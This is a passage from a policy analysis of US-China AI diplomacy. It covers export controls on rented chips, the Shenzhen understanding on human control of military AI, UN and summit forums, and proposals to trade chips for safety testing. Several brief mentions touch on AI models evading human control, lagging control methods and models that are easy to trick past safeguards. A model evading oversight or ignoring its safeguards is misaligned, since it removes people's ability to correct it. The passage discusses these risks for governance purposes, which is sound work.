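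The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk estimates that blocking each 10% of China's rented compute would delay the growth of its frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so blocking half would delay it by five or six months. Chinese models would probably be delayed less, because their developers can learn from American models through distillation.

BIS had eight export-control officers at embassies worldwide in 2025. Mint reports that it will have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress funds them. More officers may not be enough. According to a US indictment, an export-control officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to check a company's Nvidia servers and saw dummies carrying stickers from the real machines. The company had allegedly sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. Inspectors verifying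 an AI treaty by counting chips would also need a way to detect dummies.

### The first effects on Chinese developers

Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. Reuters reported on 26 November that the model was late, and one of its sources said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has had a major release about every six months. A person familiar with the company said the interval could grow to more than a year if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute. Lin, who relays both reports, adds that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad than some of their rivals.

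The rule probably does not explain all of Zhipu's delay. It had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported, and existing suppliers had until February to get a licence. American companies had also been making distillation harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that obstacles to distillation would affect some developers sooner, because they use the outputs of other models to refine their own between major releases. Limits on remote access matter more for the long initial training runs behind a new flagship model.

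Larger companies are better protected from the new controls. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled advanced Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, and they can fund AI from their other businesses. Even so, Tencent's president said the company would train its models more slowly. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot need to keep releasing new models to attract investors.

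Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap between Chinese and American models could widen to about nine months, from three to six. In theory, American developers could spend the extra time on safety testing. But Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" because its own AI labs were the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models.

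### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent said on CNBC the day after the meeting that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. He added that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both statements. The difference between them is important because "any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of a single target, while "major military actions" might cover only the decision to launch an attack.

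The Chinese account is more general. According to Xinhua's summary, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The summary does not mention military decisions, and it presents human control as something Xi urged, not something the two leaders agreed on.

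Trump broadly supported Bessent's version, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In Lima in 2024, both governments had published nearly identical sentences on nuclear weapons. Xi may have accepted the broader principle in conversation, or Bessent may have made a general remark about human control sound more precise than it was. Bessent had some reason to do so, since he announced no specific results on trade.

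If the two leaders agreed to what Bessent described, they went well beyond the Lima statement, and the new commitment would be harder to keep. Neither government gains by letting AI launch its nuclear weapons, but in a conventional battle, a side that lets machines decide can act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought AI for this purpose. The United States has similar ambitions, and in September its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

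Liao also warned that commanders under pressure could start relying on a machine's recommendations unless the two governments define which decisions humans must make. A commander could approve every target an AI system suggests, spending only a few seconds on each, and still be technically involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

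There is little reason to think the chip rule led to the understanding. On 10 November, six days before BIS released the rule, Bessent said he expected the AI dialogue to cover ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The subject was therefore already on the American agenda, and the rule did not stop the leaders from discussing it at the meeting.

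### The technical session

The leaders' understanding was separate from the AI dialogue their officials were supposed to hold in November. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would have moved them from talking towards shared testing. In mid-November the dialogue was still scheduled for the days before the leaders met.

By early December neither government had publicly confirmed that it took place. Neither the Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's description of what the trip had achieved mentioned it. The Chinese commerce ministry did announce another meeting from those weeks, the first session of the new Board of Trade, which officials held by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

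Officials may have met quietly, or they may have postponed the session because of the scandal, the chip rule or an ordinary scheduling problem. Which of these happened matters because the obstacle claim predicts trouble in technical work. Two presidents can endorse human control in an hour-long meeting without revealing anything, but officials exchanging testing methods would have to discuss what their countries' models can do, days after one government had moved to cut off the other's compute.

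### Beijing's response

China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule. The commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, which The Straits Times interprets as a reference to the trade truce. The ministry also warned of unspecified countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting an export ban resume. In December 2024, in response to an earlier round of chip controls, it had banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in products from chips to military equipment. It suspended the ban as part of the 2025 truce, but only until 27 November 2026. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so renewing the ban could have put real pressure on American manufacturers. Instead, on 24 November, the commerce ministry extended the suspension.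 Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, said that Beijing was "having some patience" while the United States decided what to do, and could still act later. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce, but had a "re-escalation switch" it could use if Washington's next chip measure went further.

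This is a marked change from August 2022, when Beijing suspended climate talks over Taiwan. In November 2026 China partly did what American supporters of separate tracks have long asked, though it may have had other reasons. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told Bloomberg that Beijing saw Huang's return to Nvidia as "a huge victory", because it showed that Trump still believed in selling technology to China. If Chinese leaders expect Trump to enforce the rule weakly, they have little reason to retaliate yet.

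The rule also fits Beijing's aim of getting Chinese companies to use domestic chips. Renting Nvidia chips abroad had let them avoid official pressure to do so. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied for US permission to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but BIS returned the applications without acting. By closing the rental route, Washington pushes these companies towards Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. The bank UBS estimates that domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Beijing might have responded more harshly to a restriction on something it valued more.

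### Two predictions

Just before the rule appeared, two commentators made opposite forecasts about how the Nvidia scandal would affect the AI safety talks. On 12 November the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the scandal had come just before the talks, "extinguishing already faint hopes for cooperation on that front". The next day MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, called this the conventional wisdom and disagreed. MacCarthy expected the scandal to lead to tighter chip controls but thought the safety dialogue would probably continue.

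MacCarthy saw signs that China was ready for a more serious conversation. A committee of the World Internet Conference, which is affiliated with China's internet regulator, had just published a report on frontier AI safety that assessed risks in much the same terms as Western researchers. MacCarthy also thinks export controls are outdated and only speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. That view makes it easier to believe Beijing would not break off talks over them.

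So far MacCarthy's prediction has held up better than Thorbecke's. Washington tightened its controls, as MacCarthy expected, and three days later the two presidents discussed AI risks in person. Thorbecke's forecast would look stronger if the technical session never took place, because hopes for cooperation depended more on that work than on another statement of principle. The Shenzhen meeting is evidence against the claim that escalation over chips makes any discussion of AI safety impossible, but it does not show that the two governments can do the detailed work needed for a useful incident channel or shared testing.

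### The tests still to come

Beijing's restraint came before most of the rule's costs, and several dates in the following months could change its calculation.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami |
| End of 2026 | US officials expect to finish an investigation of Chinese industrial overcapacity, which could lead to new tariffs |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce expires unless the two governments extend it |
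| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese companies need a licence or must drop those customers |
| 2027 | The Chinese Communist Party holds a leadership congress |

The Miami summit and the truce's expiry both come before the February deadline. Beijing therefore has a reason to stay calm until it has secured an extension of the truce, but it may have to decide on that extension before it knows how many licences Washington will grant. If BIS refuses most of the licences, Chinese companies will lose their rented chips when the bargaining that encouraged restraint is already over.

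The congress gives Xi his own reason to avoid a crisis. He is widely expected to win a fourth term as leader, but he is also purging senior officials and would prefer stable relations with Washington until then. His reason is unrelated to AI safety, and after the congress he may be freer to retaliate against the same restrictions.

The US Congress could also change the chip rules. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes three measures on chips. According to MacCarthy, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling, and the MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict more chip-making equipment. Separately, the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would strengthen the Commerce Department's authority over rented chips. The Carnegie Endowment found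 that members of both parties support the act, but that industry groups object to it, as do foreign governments wary of such broad US power over an international service.

The Chip Security Act would touch on China's fear of tracking, which led its internet regulator to summon Nvidia in 2025. The AI Overwatch Act could do more damage to the present arrangement. Beijing has been managing the chip dispute through Xi's relationship with Trump, believing that Trump can restrain the officials who want tougher controls. If Congress could block chip sales itself, Trump would have less to offer Xi in return for continuing the truce or the AI dialogue.

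## The United Nations, the AI summits and rival coalitions

The United States and China negotiated their AI incident channel without other governments, although an AI disaster could affect countries outside the arrangement. Most governments have discussed AI safety at the United Nations and at a series of summits that began in 2023. The two powers need other countries' support in those forums. That need could push them to offer more on safety, or the forums could simply become another place for them to compete.

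### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed its declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together. None of the four summits so far has produced a binding text.

| Summit | United States | China | What the governments' text asked for |
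|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Joint study of severe risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Attended but did not sign | Work on shared thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Principles for open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Voluntary cooperation on access, growth and trustworthy AI |

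The Seoul summit came closest to setting a rule. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep within limits. More companies joined later. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise.

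Chip controls do not explain which countries signed the summit declarations. China endorsed the Bletchley declaration two weeks after Washington tightened the controls, but did not sign in Seoul seven months later, although the controls had changed little since. The United States refused to sign in Paris after a change of president, and Britain refused as well. Vice President JD Vance warned there that heavy regulation could kill the AI industry.

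The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with more than 80 other countries. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), so Washington could endorse it and still oppose global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, called that same week for firmly rejecting attempts at such governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

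As more countries signed, the summits' main subject moved from catastrophic risk to access and economic growth. This is partly because of the US–China rivalry, but also because many of the newcomers have no frontier developers to regulate and are more worried about being left behind.

### Votes at the United Nations

In March 2024 the United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safe and trustworthy systems. China led another in July, on helping poorer countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. China's resolution also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, language Beijing uses elsewhere to oppose export controls. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither is binding or covers military AI.

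That September, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular meeting on AI governance, the Global Dialogue. The Assembly set out the terms for both in August 2025, again without a vote. The consensus had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and most American allies voted in favour.

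The panel published its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) highlights the panel's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling about every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

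Delegations from 163 countries then met in Geneva on 6–7 July for the first Global Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This gives less reason to hope that a wider group of governments will press the United States and China for stricter limits.

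The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth, but it gave little sign that it wanted the UN to do more. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027 and will be the last under its present mandate.

### Two clubs and a network of testers

China has meanwhile created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. Its stated purpose, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), is to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". By November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported.

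WAICO's founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the EU was among the original 29. Participants at a July policy forum, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, dismissed WAICO as mostly an "optics exercise" with no clear commitments and few African members. They were right about the commitments, but ten of the 29 founders were African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

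The American counterpart is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the EU. Its members make or control much of what the AI supply chain needs, from South Korean memory to Dutch lithography machines, so it has far more economic weight than WAICO.

Pax Silica is not a safety body. At its June summit, 35 governments signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), which supports a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and wider access to compute. On 15 November the United States and nine partners went further and agreed to protect sensitive technologies together. Their agreement, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), concerns theft, sabotage and hostile control of infrastructure. It proposes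 a working group on the "security and resilience" of AI but does not mention people losing control of an AI system.

An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models, comes closest to shared testing. Its members have run joint tests and compared their methods. The United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched the network in November 2024 without China.

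Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that the network's focus has also narrowed under the Trump administration, to cybersecurity and whether models do what their developers intend. Washington and Beijing have the most in common on these subjects. China set up a counterpart to the institutes in 2025, so each side has a body that could exchange methods with the other if both governments allowed it.

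The institutes can test many Chinese models even with China left out, because these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. But testers with only a download cannot see how the developer trained the model or what it is preparing to release, and they have no regular way to report their findings to the developer.

### Access to chips and models

Washington and Beijing both use technology to attract partners. Under Pax Silica, the State Department plans to fund a system for certifying shipments of chips and minerals so that they clear customs faster, beginning in Panama. At the New Delhi summit, the White House offered countries financing to buy American AI, as well as technical volunteers through the Peace Corps.

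American models became part of the bargaining in June, when an export order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Days later, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to such models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). By then, many Pax Silica signatories were asking for reassurance that they would not be cut off.

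China's main attraction is its open-weight models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank, argues that Beijing's bid to lead on governance would win little support without them. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have been downloaded nearly a billion times. But countries can download the models without joining WAICO, though that could change if Beijing restricted foreign downloads, which officials have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Membership is more likely to bring some of the 5,000 training places China has promised and perhaps a say in the organisation's standards.

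Some governments have avoided choosing a side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and was a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. Joining the American group does not guarantee easy access to chips. Singapore signed the declaration of 15 November, and the next day's chip rule put it under a licence requirement. The requirement also covered Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, three founding members of WAICO. The Indonesian or Brazilian government could reasonably conclude that it needs a second supplier.

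A country that depends on foreign chips and models has reason to avoid strict rules that might annoy its supplier. In a longer analysis of why cooperation on AI is failing, Chatham House argues that middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier AI industry to match that of the US or China, no longer want strict governance because they worry about access to the technology. The governments' preference for capacity-building at the UN is consistent with this argument, as is the June joint statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes that statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

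Still, fear of losing access is hard to separate from other motives. The EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. According to Chatham House, fear of an American backlash, industry lobbying and worry about slow growth all contributed to Europe's retreat. European companies would have complained about the cost of the AI Act even if China had no AI industry.

### Waiting for a crisis

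Chatham House also argues that US–China competition has brought discussions on global AI governance "to a standstill". The United States has no incentive to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept outside inspection of its models and training. A durable system may therefore emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing would hurt political leaders more than cooperating would.

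The point about American incentives is overstated. A domestic law can stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model, but not a Chinese company, whose model could harm Americans just as badly. Restraining Chinese companies is the main thing Washington would gain from an agreement. The claim about China is more plausible, although neither government has yet asked the other to accept inspections of this kind.

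The same analysis identifies obstacles that have little to do with the rivalry. International institutions cannot enforce rules, and governments lack the staff and computing power to examine models that private companies own. Britain gave its safety institute £100 million over two years, less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Governments also increasingly disagree about basic facts. If this is right, ending the chip dispute would remove only one of several barriers.

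The standstill was not complete. In 2026 the two governments opened a dialogue and agreed to create an incident channel while the chip dispute continued. But neither step limits what a developer may build, so both are consistent with the narrower claim that binding rules are out of reach for now.

They also fit the idea that alarm comes before cooperation. Mild scares over Mythos and the Hugging Face intrusion led to a modest agreement, and a disaster might lead to a more ambitious one.

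The Cold War record is less encouraging. The Cuban missile crisis hastened the hotline, but the U-2 incident set back the test ban, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles in 1972 without a crisis to prompt them. An AI disaster could also set talks back if one country blamed the other for it, especially before investigators had established what happened.

The claim is also hard to test. AI now causes alarm so often that almost any future agreement will follow an alarm, and it will be easy to say afterwards that the alarm caused it. A fairer test would be whether governments ever adopt binding limits in a year without such alarms.

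Waiting is dangerous. The UN panel warned that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it. If rules tend to follow crises, governments would benefit from agreeing on definitions, contacts and draft texts before a crisis, because they will have little time afterwards.

### Competing to offer governance

Some commentators think the rivalry gives the two powers a reason to offer more governance. Emmie Hine of the Yale Digital Ethics Center makes a version of this argument in *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. In July 2025 the United States published a plan for "winning the race", and days later China published one for global governance. Hine thinks the Chinese plan left Washington to choose between engaging and looking obstructive.

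The two UN resolutions of 2024 are the best evidence for this view. The United States and China each wanted credit for leading and needed votes from developing countries, and the General Assembly adopted two resolutions when it might otherwise have adopted one or none.

Since then the competition has been lopsided. China proposed WAICO in 2025, and in Shanghai the following July Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to make AI safer. Washington responded mainly with export financing and supply-chain agreements. When India signed the Pax Silica declaration in February, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the partnership, said it would counter efforts that might constrain technological progress, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026). Hine had doubted that the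 administration would agree to serious talks on global governance, and at the UN that doubt has proved correct.

China's offer may not make AI much safer either. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak institute CEIAS, argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that WAICO treats governance largely as a matter of giving AI capabilities to countries that lack them. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through the adoption of Chinese models and infrastructure than through WAICO's documents. Some of those models are easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. WAICO could do real good by persuading Chinese developers to test more rigorously, but it has not yet announced any requirement that they do so.

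Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, warns in the same collection that WAICO could make state control of information seem normal. Its members could then promote that approach in more influential organisations. Xi's phrase "human control" is also ambiguous, and Chatham House interprets it as meaning, in practice, control by Communist Party bodies. American officials can agree with Xi that people should be able to stop an AI system and still reject Party control.

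Werbach argues that American withdrawal gives China more influence in international organisations but may also make those organisations less important. A safety standard that China persuades the UN to adopt will have little effect on American frontier models if Washington ignores it.

### Acting without either power

Other governments could also start without them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends small coalitions that pool computing power or agree on standards for particular problems, such as detecting deepfakes. At the Geneva Dialogue, Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would keep their own laws but adopt common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents. A developer could then test a model once and use the results in several countries.

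The commentary concedes that none of this can bind the United States or China. But middle powers still have some leverage. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, and most major AI companies have agreed to follow a voluntary EU code on safety, security and transparency. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply equipment and materials needed to make every advanced chip. They could in principle ask for safety commitments in return for cooperating on export controls. So far they have joined an American coalition whose published aims are secure supplies and growth.

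A small country that withheld a vital component in such bargaining could face retaliation from either power. Coalitions with different standards could also make the present confusion worse. The UN panel already counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, most of them voluntary.

Incident reporting is a more promising starting point, because the United States and China have yet to publish a definition of an AI incident and others are already working on theirs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has a system for classifying AI incidents, and California and New York have coordinated their own definitions, as Tanner and colleagues report. If enough governments adopted compatible definitions, American and Chinese officials could use them without either side having to accept the other's wording.

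## Proposals to trade chips for safety commitments

Washington has used chips as leverage in negotiations over rare earths, but it has not made chip sales depend on a Chinese promise about AI safety. Analysts disagree about whether it should, and between them they propose four policies.

| Policy | Chip controls | Safety talks |
|---|---|---|
| Linkage | Washington eases them in return for safety commitments | The two governments bargain over both subjects together |
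| Separate tracks | They may tighten or loosen, but officials keep them out of the safety talks | Officials exchange information and methods without bargaining |
| Pressure | Washington keeps or tightens them | Washington seeks limits from a position of strength |
| Relaxation | Washington loosens some of them to reduce tension | Talks become more productive as trust recovers |

Three questions help to compare these proposals. Can a government take back what it gave if the other side cheats? Can it check whether the other side is keeping its safety promise? And would the weaker side do better to wait?

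### Easing controls in return for safety

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in early 2023. In an April 2026 opinion article in the New York Times, he argued that they had failed and that the US and China should negotiate an AI safety agreement, as the superpowers did on nuclear weapons. He told The Wire China in May that he would not give up the controls unilaterally, but that if a deal required the "sweetener" of loosening them, that would be "a trade worth considering".

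Mallaby wants both governments to review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and to stop developers from publishing the weights of dangerous ones. Nobody can recall a downloaded model or switch it off during an attack. Mallaby contrasts this with a recent cyberattack in Mexico in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast debate with Chris McGuire. Anthropic and OpenAI could cut off the hackers in that attack because they were using Claude and ChatGPT.

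He says the controls failed because Chinese models are only about six months behind, but "failed" is too strong. The controls have limited China's compute much more than the quality of its models. His argument also creates a problem for trading chips for safety commitments. Beijing has little reason to offer commitments for the removal of controls that barely slow China, so if it would offer major ones, the controls are probably working. A trade makes sense only if Beijing wants the chips more than Washington fears selling them.

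Chinese officials have asked for looser controls more directly, in Geneva in 2024 and reportedly again during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. It is less clear what they would give in return. Even in The Economist's account of the Geneva talks, which comes closest to describing a trade, lifting the controls would have led only to a discussion of safety.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that Washington should not even contemplate a trade much like Mallaby's, in which China would get better chips in return for limits on its open-source models. They expect Beijing to see pressure on open models as a disguised way to hold back its companies. Washington might also trade away chips for limits Beijing already intends to impose. The head of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby that the company might not be able to keep its models open for much longer. Mallaby replies that an agreement would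 still be useful, because Beijing could restrict a dangerous model at home and still let its developers export it.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, raised a different objection in a debate with Mallaby. He argued that it would be hard to define what an AI treaty forbids, because the same model can do both harmless and harmful work, whereas a civilian nuclear reactor looks nothing like a bomb. This objection is weaker against an agreement on testing, which would need to list dangerous abilities but not forbidden uses.

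### Exchanging a shipment for a promise

A government that trades chips for a promise cannot recall them if the buyer stops keeping it, which the buyer can do at any time. Suppose Washington offers 600,000 advanced chips, about as many H200s as were waiting in Hong Kong in 2026. In return, Beijing promises that for three years its developers will test every frontier model before release and hold back any that could help someone make a biological weapon. The other numbers in this example are invented. Beijing gains 10 from every 100,000 chips and loses 4 through delays and lost sales for every six months it keeps the promise.

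If all the chips arrive at the start, Beijing gains 60 before its developers have tested anything. It then loses 24 over three years by keeping its promise, and receives no more chips for doing so. Beijing might keep testing anyway because it cares about the danger, but in that case the chips weren't needed to persuade it.

Staged deliveries are safer. If 100,000 chips arrive after every six months of testing, China gains 6 each time it complies, and the United States can withhold the rest if it discovers a breach. Imperfect checks can still deter cheating. A government that skips the tests saves 4 but loses a delivery worth 10 if inspectors catch it, so cheating is no better than complying once the chance of detection reaches 40%.

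The bargain weakens as Chinese chips improve, because American chips become worth less to Beijing. Once a delivery is worth 5 to Beijing, inspectors need an 80% chance of catching a breach. Below 4, the delivery is worth less than the cost of testing, and better inspection would not help. Washington would then have to offer better chips, which is what opponents of linkage fear most. Beijing also has no reward for testing after the last delivery, so the two governments would need to keep renewing the deal or make testing a legal requirement at home.

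China would also risk imposing costly tests on its companies, only for a new US president or Congress to stop the deliveries, much as Congress reduced the Soviet Union's reward under the Jackson–Vanik amendment. Small, frequent deliveries would limit China's loss as well.

Renting out chips is easier to reverse than selling them. McGuire points out in the debate with Mallaby that if Washington sold chips and later changed its mind, a ban on new sales would take a few years to have its full effect. A cloud company could cut off a Chinese customer at once. Washington could try this under the November 2026 rule on remote access by making the rule's licences depend on safety testing. Triolo, an industry analyst, sees no evidence that Chinese companies linked to the military would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud. If they would not, renting would be less of a military risk than selling.

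But a concession that Washington can cancel instantly is worth less to Beijing, which already feared that the H20 had a remote off switch. Renting is also only partly reversible, because a developer that has finished training a model on rented chips keeps the model when the access ends.

The testing promise is difficult to check. Outsiders can repeat the tests on an open-weight model, but only after its release, when it is too late to withhold it. The location checks in the Chip Security Act, described in Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), would help enforce the terms of a sale, but they would not show whether a chip's owner has tested a model.

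Evaluators working inside an AI company could learn more than outsiders. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier developer give independent evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access to its models and training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and he has committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to accepting them. The Chinese government is unlikely to let American evaluators work inside Alibaba. Chinese evaluators could do the job, but the US government would need a reason to believe their reports.

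### Offering something other than chips

MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, suggests a different reward for testing. American officials are moving towards a ban on Chinese models, and Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's. Bans would be expensive for both countries. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business AI use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

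Under this proposal, a neutral body would set tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would certify the models that passed. American rules could require platforms such as Hugging Face to refuse any foreign open model without a certificate. China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one.

This scheme does better than a chip deal on two of the three questions. The auditors test the model itself, so Washington does not have to rely on a developer's word. Washington can also withdraw a certificate, although anyone who has already downloaded the model will keep their copy. Chinese companies would get a visible benefit in continued access to American customers. The scheme's main weakness is that it would not cover models that Chinese developers used only internally or sold only in China.

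Access to an American model is another possible reward. China Books Review's *Before parity* predicts that Mythos will push Washington towards stricter chip controls and suggests offering Beijing "highly controlled access" to the model in return for restraint. A company can end access in seconds, but a customer could first copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic has refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and Triolo calls access for Chinese institutions "politically radioactive" in Washington.

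### Talking without bargaining

Several analysts would keep rewards such as chip access out of the safety talks. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls this approach "AI safety in parallel": each government reduces the dangers because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the talks help both do it well. Officials could compare ways of testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade human control. Because some of this knowledge also helps developers build dangerous systems, Sheehan would share only techniques that add far more safety than capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably qualify.

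Singer also rejects "chips for safety" and says officials should not share some information, such as specialist knowledge of biology or how they get models to disclose sensitive data. Singer thinks Beijing has become a better partner since 2024 without getting chips in exchange. Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled Anthropic's.

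Under separate tracks, neither government gives the other anything it might want back, and neither has to prove that it is keeping a promise. Sheehan thinks officials who meet regularly can tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about a risk, which would give them some confidence in the other side's competence even if they don't trust its intentions. But people can understand a danger and do nothing about it, and Sheehan accepts that talks cannot guarantee action.

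Separate tracks may deliver somewhat more than their supporters expected. Triolo had suggested the dialogue could set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations and other dangers. In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than the next phase could achieve. Two months later, the governments agreed to create an incident channel but did not define any red lines.

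### Would safety work done for chips be half-hearted?

Sheehan's main objection to trading chips for safety commitments is that AI safety is a complicated, changing problem, so progress requires people who want to solve it. A government that does the work only as a "half-hearted concession" will do it badly. Sheehan says Washington should walk away if Chinese officials want only looser chip controls.

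The best reply is that a government may need a visible gain before it accepts limits. Mallaby's Chinese translator told him that some of China's elite discuss safety seriously, but that the Communist Party has little will to do anything except accelerate. A Chinese regulator who wanted stricter tests would have to persuade party officials, as well as companies that fear delays. Access to chips would give people who care little about safety a reason to agree.

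Whether this reply works depends on which commitments Washington wants in exchange for chips. If it wants safety testing, a reluctant developer can choose easy tests or stop as soon as a model passes, and outsiders may never notice. It is harder for a government to cheat on a commitment to answer an incident line or let inspectors count the chips in a building, even if it is reluctant. Sheehan's objection is therefore strong against trading chips for research or testing, but weaker against trading them for simple, countable limits.

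The separate-tracks approach suits work both governments already want to do, but it gives neither a reason to accept a limit it would otherwise reject. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and acknowledges that his approach may not be enough.

### A Chinese scholar's agenda

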